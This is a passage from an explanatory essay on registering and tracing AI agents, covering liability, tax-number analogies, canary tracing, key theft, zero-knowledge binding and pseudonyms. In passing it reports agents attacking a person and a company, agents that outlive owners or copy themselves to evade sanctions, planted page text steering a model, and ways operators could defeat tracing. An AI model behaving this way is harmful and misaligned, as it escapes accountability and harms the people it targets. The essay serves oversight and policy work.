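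Even if the entry is correct, an investigator at a consumer agency might not be able to see Laura's name, because the IRS generally has to keep tax information confidential. An agent register that relied on the EIN record would need an agreement with the IRS. Without one, it would still have to ask the company for the name.

### Being named and being liable

Finding Laura does not establish that she owes Omar anything. Tax law already treats identification and liability separately. If a company withholds tax from its employees' wages and then spends the money, the IRS can make individuals pay the full amount. The IRS's *Trust fund recovery penalty* says the liable person could be an officer, a partner, an employee or an agent with authority over the company's funds. The person must have acted wilfully, for example by paying other bills instead. The agency's staff manual calls responsibility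 "a function of duty, status and authority", so the name on the EIN application does not determine who is responsible. If Laura's finance director knowingly used the tax money to pay the landlord, the director might owe the penalty and Laura might not.

An agent register could establish whom to contact, who must keep the entry correct and who has the power to stop the agent. The entry would also be evidence that the person named in it controlled the agent. A court or legislature would still have to decide whether an owner pays for every harm or only for harm caused by carelessness, whether the vendor shares the cost, and whether limited liability protects the person behind a company.

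Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a Google DeepMind paper, that owners may escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee what their agent decided. The owner would keep the profits while others bore the losses. One remedy the paper suggests comes from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to trade with, and was liable only up to its value. An agent's owner could similarly be required to put money in escrow or buy insurance. If the law allowed it, victims could then collect some compensation without proving that the owner was at fault, but a large claim might exhaust the fund.

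Making the named person liable for everything the agent does would give owners a strong reason to hire a nominee with no money. If being named had no consequences, owners could hire a nominee for almost nothing. A more workable rule would penalise the named person for a false or outdated entry and let the ordinary courts decide who is liable for the agent's actions.

### Tracing an agent that has no number

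*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. Most capable agents rent a model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which logs each request under a customer's account. A victim can't see that account, and the vendor can't see what the agent does elsewhere. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies investigated separately, and the source became clear only when their investigations connected.

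The method joins the two halves with a *canary*, a distinctive signal that the agent will read and pass on to its model:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team.
2. That body puts a canary in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message, and notes the time.
3. It asks the vendors to search their logs for the canary within a short period around that time.
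4. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or give the account details to investigators who have legal authority to receive them.

A canary can be as simple as a made-up reference number. In tests with conversations and practice hacking challenges, such numbers worked every time, as long as the operator did not filter what the agent read. On web pages, the software that prepares a page for the agent sometimes removed the number before the agent could read it.

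An operator who wants to hide could strip out anything that looks like a code, so Chocron and colleagues also tested canaries made of meaning and style. For conversations, they listed 30 writing habits, secretly chose five (one of 142,506 possible combinations) and worked them into the messages that the agent received. The vendor's software then looked for conversations with at least three of the five.

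| Test | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 other conversations were under way at the vendor during the search period, the search would return about 15 false matches alongside the right one. Using nine habits and a threshold of six would reduce the false matches to about two, but the search would then find the right conversation only 79% of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a list of candidates for a person to review. Police could also repeat the test with a new set of habits and see which account matched twice.

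The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to detect. Operators who knew about the method could make it less reliable, especially in conversations, by rewriting what their agents read, but this also removed information the agents needed.

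The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs entirely on computers that its operator controls, and it depends on vendors keeping logs and cooperating. Investigators usually have to reach the agent while it is still active or guess where it will go next. Even a correct match leads only to the account that pays for the model. If a travel company offers an assistant to its customers, that account belongs to the company rather than to the customer using the assistant. A criminal may also have opened the account under a false name.

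MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would have been a good candidate for tracing. It was reading replies on GitHub and using rented models, so GitHub could have posted a reference number and asked each model vendor to look for it. Even without a register of agents, that might have led to the operator's accounts before the operator came forward. Tracing could help find owners who never registered, but it cannot replace numbers for everyday use, because a shop needs to know whose agent it is dealing with before a sale.

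### Agents with no known owner

Some agents may have no owner who can be found. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Other agents may have owners hidden behind anonymous companies or decentralised networks. Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to become common, though they do not estimate how many there will be. They conclude that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor will not be enough.

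An issuer should refuse a number to any agent that has no owner when it applies. But an agent could also lose its owner later, and cancelling its number then could hurt people who depend on the agent. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an AI that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. It might work well for years without an owner, then become harmful as it or the world changes.

A court could appoint a custodian for an agent like that. The role would be more like an executor's than a guardian's, because the custodian would have to protect the agent's users and creditors rather than the agent itself. The custodian would need the agent's keys and the power to shut it down. Without them, the custodian would be a nominee with no control over the agent. Few people would take the role unless the agent could pay them and the law protected them from claims about what it had done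 before their appointment.

Leibo and colleagues suggest acting against the agent itself, as maritime law does with ships. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can therefore "arrest" the ship and, if nobody appears to defend it and pay the claim, order the sale of the ship or its cargo. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money, stop its software, or revoke the registration that allows it to do business.

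The analogy is strongest for an agent with money in a bank, because the bank can obey a court order even if nobody knows the owner. It is weaker for the software itself, because an agent can copy itself and apply for a new number, while an arrested ship stays in the harbour. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a "phoenix company", which reopens under another name to escape its debts. They suggest recording which agent created which, requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules, and having model vendors refuse agents under sanction. In one version of their scheme, an agent's supervisors and organisation would share some of the penalty, so others would hesitate to take in its copies.

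All of this depends on companies that a court can reach. An agent that ran an open model on rented computers abroad and held only cryptocurrency could ignore the loss of its registration. A deposit paid at registration would be safer for victims than searching for assets later, because the issuer would already hold the money. It would also remove the need to treat the agent as a legal person.

### When an agent changes hands

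An entry can be correct when the issuer makes it and wrong a month later. The tax rules suggest how a register could handle the most likely changes:

| Event | Number | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Stays the same | The buyer replaces the seller, and the agent gets a new key |
| New model | Stays the same | The issuer adds the model and date, and certificates for the old model lapse |
| Owner's death | Stays the same, but suspended | The executor takes over or closes the entry |
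| Owner's bankruptcy | Stays the same | Whoever now controls the owner's assets takes over |
| Change of class | Stays the same | The owner supplies any extra evidence that the new class requires |
| Disuse | Lapses, and nobody else can have it | The entry remains, with the date |

Because the agent keeps its number after a sale, complaints and suspensions follow it to its new owner. Otherwise, an owner could clear an agent's history by selling it to a friend. Estonia's agent code would belong to the person rather than to the agent, so a buyer would run the agent under the buyer's own code, and the agent's history would stay with the seller.

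The IRS's 60-day deadline would be too long for a busy agent. One that made a purchase every minute would make 86,400 in that time, all under the wrong person's name. The seller should remain responsible until the buyer has accepted the entry, and only then hand over control. The agent needs a new key because the seller may have kept a copy of the old one.

A death is harder to handle because the person who should report it has died. The IRS checks for a date of death when someone applies for an EIN, but that check misses a responsible party who dies later. An agent register could compare its entries with death records every week and suspend any agent whose responsible party has died. A suspended agent might still finish tasks its owner had already paid for, but it should make no new commitments until the executor decides what to do with it.

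### When an unused number should lapse

ITINs offer a model for expiry. An ITIN expires on 31 December of the third consecutive year in which nobody uses it on a federal tax return. If someone used one for tax year 2022 but not for 2023, 2024 or 2025, it expires on 31 December 2026. By October 2025, the IRS had issued about 31 million ITINs, of which about 5 million were active, according to TIGTA. Some of the others became inactive because their holders exchanged them for SSNs, rather than through disuse.

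EINs do not expire this way, and many are idle. TIGTA found in 2018 that only 31% of the 30.9 million EINs the IRS issued between July 2010 and February 2017 had appeared on a business tax return. Some holders had wanted one just to open a bank account. An idle number is useful to a thief because its owner may never notice the misuse.

An agent register should keep lapsed entries, as it would suspended ones, so that an investigator can still find out who was responsible at the time. Before 2008, the IRS deleted certain EINs from its main business file every year. This stopped people from using those EINs to report false wages, but it also prevented the IRS from looking up information about the numbers later.

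The ITIN rule, under which unused numbers lapse, has a serious gap if applied to agents. An agent that outlives its owner and pays for its own servers is in constant use, so its number would never lapse. The register should instead require the owner to confirm the entry regularly, as US tax preparers must renew their numbers every year. The number would then lapse after the owner died. The owner would have to confirm with something the agent does not have, such as an ID card and PIN, so that the agent could not renew its own number.

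A yearly confirmation would suit most agents. Three years is too long for software that may change owners or purposes within weeks, but a 90-day limit would be a nuisance for an agent that works only during tax season. Renewal should also involve a real check. TIGTA's *Administration of the Individual Taxpayer Identification Number Program* recommended that the IRS start automatically rejecting renewal applications that lacked the required tax return.

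Lawmakers would also have to decide whether renewal covers the period in which the number had lapsed. The IRS treats a renewed ITIN as valid from the date it was first issued. TIGTA identified 43,604 returns processed in 2023 and 2024 on which people received $138.8 million in refundable credits even though their ITINs had expired before the returns were due. The auditors think this practice defeats the law's ban on claiming such credits retroactively. The IRS replied that it had followed its published guidance, and agreed only to ask the Treasury to consider a change.

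For agents, renewal should apply only from the day it happens. If an agent's number lapsed in March and its owner renewed it in June, a shop checking the register in July should be able to see that the agent had no valid number in April. Otherwise, an owner could leave an agent unregistered for months and renew its number only after someone complained.

A lapse or revocation also has to reach every system that relies on the number. TIGTA's *Some Legal Requirements to Deactivate Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers* (2018) reported that the IRS had not fully carried out the expiry law and had failed to deactivate 89,105 ITINs. Accounting Today's *IRS overlooks fraudulent ITIN applications* reported that another audit found 8,110 revoked ITINs still valid in the IRS's main file of individual taxpayers. The IRS had only its own systems to update, but an agent's number might be on the approved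 lists of thousands of shops and banks, and any that did not check again would keep accepting it.

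## How a number is checked and what it reveals

An agent's number is useful only if someone asks for it and can tell whether the agent has a right to use it. Tax numbers meet the first condition because US law requires clients, banks and other payers to ask for them.

### Why payers ask for tax numbers

Suppose a magazine pays June, a freelance illustrator, $5,000 for a cover. The magazine has to report the payment to the IRS because it is above the reporting threshold, which rose from $600 to $2,000 for many kinds of payment in 2026. The regulation in the eCFR requires June to give the magazine her tax number when it asks. She must also certify under penalties of perjury that the number is correct, according to the IRS's *Backup withholding*.

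If June gives no number, the magazine must withhold 24% of her fee, or $1,200, and send it to the IRS, which is called backup withholding. She gets credit for the $1,200 on her tax return, so an honest freelancer loses only the use of the money for some months. Telling the magazine that she has applied for a number does not prevent the withholding, because the IRS's *General Instructions for Certain Information Returns* (2026) allow 60 days' grace for interest and dividends, but not for freelance fees.

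The magazine has reason to comply, because it may have to pay the missing tax itself if it fails to withhold. A report with a missing or wrong number can also cost it between $60 and $340, depending on how late it sends a correction, or $690 if it deliberately ignored the rule. The IRS's *Information return penalties* lists these amounts for reports due in 2027. The IRS may cancel a penalty if the magazine acted responsibly.

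June could make up a number, but if it does not match her name, the IRS notifies the magazine, which must promptly ask her for the right one. If she has not certified her number within 30 business days after the notice arrives, the magazine must withhold tax from later payments until she does. Payers can avoid this by using a service called TIN Matching to check a name and number against IRS records before they file. An agent register could offer shops a similar check, which would confirm that a name and number belong together without showing the rest of the record.

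Taxpayers appear to report income much more accurately when payers report it too. Americans report their wages with 99% accuracy, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, but the misreporting rate is about 55% for income that payers report little or not at all. Reporting is not the only cause, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS has found that reporting raises compliance significantly and that withholding raises it further. Both depend on taxpayer numbers, which the IRS needs to match a payer's report to the right person's return.

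### Who could ask agents for a number

A shop has less reason to ask. If it sells a lens to an agent without a number, it makes a sale, and if it turns the agent away, a competitor may make the sale instead. Larger organisations that many agents need could do more, and they would not always have to refuse:

| Who could ask | When | What could happen without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The agent prepares a payment | The customer has to approve it in person |
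| Card network | The agent pays a shop | The shop bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent |
| Large website | The agent opens an account or posts | The site limits how much it can do |
| Public portal | The agent files a form | The portal saves the form as a draft |

Like backup withholding, these measures delay or inconvenience honest users but do not shut anyone out. The card network's rule would also give shops a reason to ask for the number, much as liability for missing tax gives payers one.

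Some websites and card networks have begun to recognise agents. Web Bot Auth is a method for software to sign its requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. The draft has the backing of an IETF working group, unlike the registry drafts by Drake and Ihsanullah, but is not yet a finished standard.

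The software adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and a header called Signature-Agent that helps the website find the key for checking the signature. Meunier and Major explain that the website can then verify who is sending the automated traffic. Previously, a crawler's operator could pass it off as Google's by typing Google's name into a text field.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* applies the method to "signed agents", which generally take directions from an individual user. The platform they run on must comply with Cloudflare's policy and signs their requests, so a website can identify the platform but not the customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem as intermediaries hiding users from servers. If one customer of a platform with a million users abuses a site, the site may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and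 blocking all of the platform's users.

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent. Outsiders cannot easily turn the hash back into an account name, so a site could block an abusive account without learning whose it is. Rijo adds that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

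The card network Visa launched a scheme called the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. When the agent visits a shop, it sends a signed notice that it wants to look at or buy a particular product, with data that may help the shop recognise the customer. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop reassembles the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part on the way.

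Visa's scheme is close to a private version of the tax system, because Visa decides which agents get a key and works with the shops that check it. The scheme covers only shopping, and no public body would hear an appeal if Visa rejected an agent. A government register would take longer to build but could cover agents that file forms or send emails.

### Agents that show nothing

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, gives "No signature, no entry" as its first rule. A service should then check that the customer has allowed the specific action, and apply its own limits before doing anything unusual or irreversible. But Loosemore warns that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

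Backup withholding doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the payer knowing that there is a payee. A magazine that pays June notices when her number is missing, but a shop that sees an ordinary browser doesn't know that there is an agent to ask for one. Six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

Loosemore proposes putting limits on the action, whoever performs it. A pension office could ask for fresh confirmation before changing the bank account it pays into, send a receipt, and let the pensioner undo the change within a few days. This also protects people from human fraudsters, but it makes a little more work for every customer, including those who have never used an agent.

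Honest agents may even do worse than disguised ones. Systems that protect websites from abuse work hard to detect automation, because so much abuse is automated. Agents are therefore "guilty by association", according to *reCAPTCHA and agents*, a set of slides from an IETF meeting. If a site blocks agents that declare themselves and admits those that imitate Chrome, owners will learn to make their agents imitate Chrome. So a number has to bring some advantage, such as fewer puzzles to solve or a higher spending limit.

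Cloudflare thinks websites should worry less about whether a visitor is human and more about what the visitor intends and does, since there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A site that wants to stop someone from downloading its whole catalogue in an hour can limit the rate of downloads without asking for anyone's number.

A strict rule against unsigned software would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends automated access to public information, which journalists and researchers use to report news and find security flaws. An agent should therefore have to show a number when it buys, signs or publishes something, but not when it reads a public page.

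### How the SSN became a password

Anyone who asks an agent for its number needs a way to tell whether the agent is entitled to it. The United States handled this badly with the Social Security number. The government issued the first SSNs in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and from 1946 to 1972 the cards carried a warning that they were not for identification.

A Social Security number alone proves little about the person who gives it. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer in New York put a sample Social Security card in its wallets, printed with the real number of an executive's secretary, Hilda Whitcher. By the SSA's account, 5,755 people were using her number in 1943, and more than 40,000 eventually reported it as their own. The SSA cancelled the number and gave her a new one.

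Employers, banks, hospitals and universities later adopted the SSN for their own files, because almost everyone had one and it seldom changed. Many also began to treat it as a secret, even though people had already given it to every employer, and often to landlords and doctors. A bank, for example, might ask a caller for the last four digits and assume that only the right person would know them.

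In 2017, thieves stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau, including roughly 145.5 million SSNs, according to the Federal Trade Commission. A bank customer can quickly change a leaked password, but the SSA replaces a number only in limited circumstances. Public bodies have since tried to expose SSNs less. In 2018, Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, began sending out cards with random identifiers to replace cards that showed a number based on the SSN. Neither this change nor the SSA's switch to random numbers helps someone whose number is already for sale.

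An identifier has to be shared widely to be useful, which makes it a poor secret. Estonia doesn't treat its personal code as proof of identity. The code appears on invoices and class lists, and Ilves calls it "an address, not a lock". Estonians prove who they are with a card or phone, nearly 500 million times a year. Ilves says Estonia has no real problem with criminals exploiting stolen numbers, but he gives no fraud figures, and a fraudster can still talk someone into entering a PIN.

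Agent numbers should work like the Estonian code. Anyone should be able to see them, and no shop should accept one without further proof. To keep the numbers from being used as passwords, a law could make shops liable for any loss that results from accepting a number alone.

### A signed challenge

The usual proof relies on a pair of keys. The agent signs messages with a *private key*, which nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching *public key*, but cannot use it to sign. Suppose Rafael's agent wants to buy a $300 lens from the shop in Ohio:

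1. The agent gives the shop its number.
2. The shop looks up the number in the register, finds the public key and sees that nobody has suspended the agent.
3. The shop sends a *challenge*, a long random string that it will use only once.
4. The agent signs the challenge, the shop's name and the details of the order with its private key.
5. The shop checks the signature with the public key.
6. The shop checks Rafael's mandate to see whether the agent may spend $300.

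The private key never leaves the agent's side, so the shop cannot leak it. Someone who recorded the exchange could not reuse it, because the shop sends a different challenge each time. Including the shop's name in the signed reply stops a fake shop from passing on a real shop's challenge and using the reply to buy something there. Including the order stops anyone from changing one lens to ten.

In Web Bot Auth and Visa's protocol, the agent signs its request without waiting for a challenge, which saves a step. The signed request then needs an expiry time or a single-use number, or someone who stole it could send it again.

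A valid signature in step 5 shows that whoever replied could use the private key. It does not show that Rafael wanted a lens, or that the reply came from the agent he set up.

### When a key can be copied with the agent

If an agent keeps its private key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the agent also gets the key. People usually notice when they lose an ID card, but the original agent would keep working as before, so Rafael might discover the theft only when he sees a payment he does not recognise.

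*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone who steals an agent's signing key could replace the agent's program with a malicious one, sign its messages with the stolen key and pass every check. The signature shows that the sender has the key, but not which code is running. Human users have the same weakness, except that a thief who copies a person's card cannot also copy the person.

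The same problem can arise without theft. If Rafael makes ten copies of his agent to search faster, each can show the same number and the same mandate to spend $500 a day. Ten shops might each accept a $500 order, and he would owe $5,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the total spent by all the copies, and only someone who sees all the payments, such as his bank, can enforce it.

Owners and issuers could reduce the danger in several ways:

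- **Keep the key elsewhere.** A chip or a separate signing service can hold it, as in the upper tiers of Drake's scheme, so that copying the agent does not copy the key.
- **Replace the key often.** A stolen key that expires after an hour is worth less than one that lasts a year, as long as the thief cannot also obtain the next one.
- **Number the signatures.** If a shop in Ohio and a shop in Lyon both receive signature 501, two copies must be at work. Somebody would have to collect the count from every shop, and would then know where the agent had been.

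None of these establishes that the agent is running the software its owner chose. Lin and colleagues try to prove that too.

### Binding Agent ID

Binding Agent ID, or BAID, links an agent to a verified person without publishing the person's name. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a customer could prove that a bank has checked their passport and that they are over 18, without showing the passport or giving their date of birth.

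Registration and use would work as follows:

1. An approved institution checks the user's documents and signs a credential.
2. The user sends a proof of that credential to a program on a blockchain, which registers a user ID with no name attached.
3. The user registers an agent. Its identifier combines the user ID and a name for the agent with fingerprints of its code and its settings.
4. When someone starts the agent, it compares the person's face with a stored template and produces a proof that they match. The proof does not disclose the face.
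5. As the agent works, it produces further proofs that the registered code carried out each step. Each new proof also covers the earlier ones, so nobody can remove or reorder a step.
6. The counterparty checks the latest proof, and a signed permission that shows what the user has allowed.

A thief with a copied key but different code would fail at step 5. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on an ordinary Apple computer:

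| Proof | Time to create | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person started the agent | 15 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| The settings match the register | 31 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| First step of the task | 40 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Second step | 38 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
| Third step | 38 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

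A shop can check a proof quickly enough, but creating the proofs is slow. An agent that took 100 steps to plan a holiday would spend more than an hour creating them, and if the proofs kept growing at the same rate, the last one would be about 25 MB. That might be acceptable for a large purchase such as a house, but not for a small one such as lunch.

Registration also costs money. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Registering one user and one agent takes about 898,000 units. At a fee of one gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit and an ether price of $3,000, both chosen for illustration, registration would cost $2.69. If the network were busy and the fee rose to 20 gwei, it would cost about $54. Changing an agent's entry takes about 129,000 units, so frequent software updates would add to the cost.

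The design has problems that faster computers would not fix. The proofs cover the agent's own program, but most agents send queries to a model on a vendor's servers. BAID can prove that an answer came from the vendor, but not that the answer was sensible. If planted text on a web page caused the model to choose the wrong lens, the verified program would still make the purchase and the proof would be valid. The face check is also awkward for an agent that pays bills while its owner sleeps.

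Anonymity also complicates complaints, because a shop would have a user ID but no name. Some organization would need the power to match the ID to a person. The institution that checked the documents is the obvious choice, but it could do this only if the system kept a link between its customer and the user ID.

### What shops could learn by comparing notes

BAID keeps names off the blockchain, but it publishes which agents belong to each user ID. Anyone could therefore see that the same unnamed person owns a travel agent, a shopping agent and an agent that deals with a clinic. Someone who saw a single order with a delivery address could then work out who owns all three.

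Any number that stays the same everywhere creates a privacy risk, because it can be used to link different companies' records about the same person. Suppose Sofia's agent uses one number to order her medicine, book a flight to a job interview and look for a cheaper flat. The pharmacy, the airline and the letting agency each learn one fact about her. If they sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can match them by the agent's number and conclude that she is ill, short of money and about to leave her job.

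Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, raised this problem in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), after several groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco discussed how to identify agents. She points out that companies already track people across websites, but agents could expose much more. A visit to an airline's website reveals an interest in flying, while an instruction to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a budget and the wish to keep an interview secret from an employer.

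She asks why anyone needs to identify the agent. A court may need to know who is liable, and a site may want to keep out attackers or offer agents a quicker way to get information. Some businesses have another motive, because an agent that compares prices without looking at advertisements threatens their income. Each purpose requires different information, and some don't require identity. A shop can confirm that an agent has authority to spend $300 without learning who gave it that authority.

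### A different number for each counterparty

Sofia could keep most of these records apart if her agent used a separate *pseudonym*, or substitute number, with each business. An issuer could compute them from a secret that it holds for her:

pseudonym = H(Sofia's secret, name of the business)

Here H is a hash function. The pharmacy's name always produces the same pseudonym, so the pharmacy recognises her agent when it returns. The airline's name produces an unrelated one, and neither business can work out the other's. Each pseudonym also needs its own pair of keys, since a shared public key would link the pseudonyms as a shared number would.

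| | One number everywhere | One pseudonym per business | A new number every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a shop recognise a returning agent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a shop ban it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can two shops match records by number? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a court find the owner? | If the issuer keeps the name | If the issuer keeps the name and the secret | If the issuer keeps a list of every number |

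The issuer bases the pseudonym on Sofia's secret rather than on a particular agent, so all her agents would show the same pseudonym at a given restaurant. The restaurant could then limit each person to one table without learning Sofia's name. Sofia must not be able to choose a new secret herself, or she could return under a new pseudonym after a ban.

The Hashed User ID that Rijo describes might protect privacy in the same way, depending on how platforms compute it. Each site receives a different string if the platform includes the website's name in the calculation, but if the platform hashes only the account name, every site receives the same string and could use it to track the user across sites.

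Pseudonyms have drawbacks. If Sofia's agent cheated the pharmacy, the pharmacy could not warn the airline by quoting the agent's number. It would have to report the agent to the issuer, which could suspend all the pseudonyms at once. The issuer would also learn where Sofia shops if every business contacted it before each sale. To avoid this, the issuer could give her agent credentials in advance that businesses can check on their own. If these credentials lasted 24 hours, a suspended agent might keep working for up to a day.

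Businesses can still match records by delivery address, payment card or phone number. Pseudonyms therefore help most with services that need none of these, such as a forum or a search for a flat. Company agents rarely need pseudonyms. A retailer, for example, wants its customers to know whose refund agent they are dealing with.

Someone still has to hold Sofia's secret. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes this as a trilemma, in which a system for limiting abuse can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Pseudonyms from one issuer make Sofia anonymous to shops and accountable to a court, but she has to trust that central issuer.

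### Agent numbers as a means of control

The most serious objection to agent numbers concerns that central body. As people delegate more to agents, a government with access to the register could learn whom they meet, what they read and which illnesses they have. It could also suspend a critic's number. If banks, railways and public offices all required one, a single order could stop the critic from using an agent with any of them.

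Safety checks would make this worse, since an inspector might see most of what an owner has told the agent. A democracy might restrict access to that information by law, but many people live in countries where no independent court would enforce such a restriction.

One reply is that an agent can be given a number without being inspected. Chan and colleagues treat identifying an agent, certifying its behaviour and linking it to a person as separate jobs, so an issuer could register Sofia's agent without reading anything it has stored. Registering agents this way avoids the worst of the danger from safety checks, provided that lawmakers do not add such checks later. There is a real risk that they will, since the SSN was created to track earnings and ended up in hospital files.

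Lawmakers could also require less disclosure from private people than from organisations. Companies and public bodies would register their agents openly. A private person's agent would show only a pseudonym, and the issuer would release the person's name only on a court order. This would reflect the greater power of organisations and still let a fraud victim find the person responsible. But criminals would try to pass off their business agents as personal ones, and requiring a court order offers little protection where judges do what the government wants.

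Technical safeguards have a similar limit. Pseudonyms can stop a pharmacy and an airline from matching their records, and splitting names and keys between two organisations can stop a thief from getting both. Neither stops a government that can order both organisations to hand over their records. The only reliable protection is not to create the records, which means letting people do some things through an agent without a number.

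Payments are the easiest place to require an agent to have a number. Banks must already identify their customers, so the number would give a government less new information, especially if the shop saw only a pseudonym. Speech is much harder, because a rule strict enough to identify the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would also identify a dissident whose agent publishes criticism of a minister. A site such as GitHub could require numbers from agents that contribute code and leave them free to publish elsewhere without one. That would have let GitHub trace Rathbun's account, but the blog post attacking Shambaugh could still have appeared anonymously on another site.
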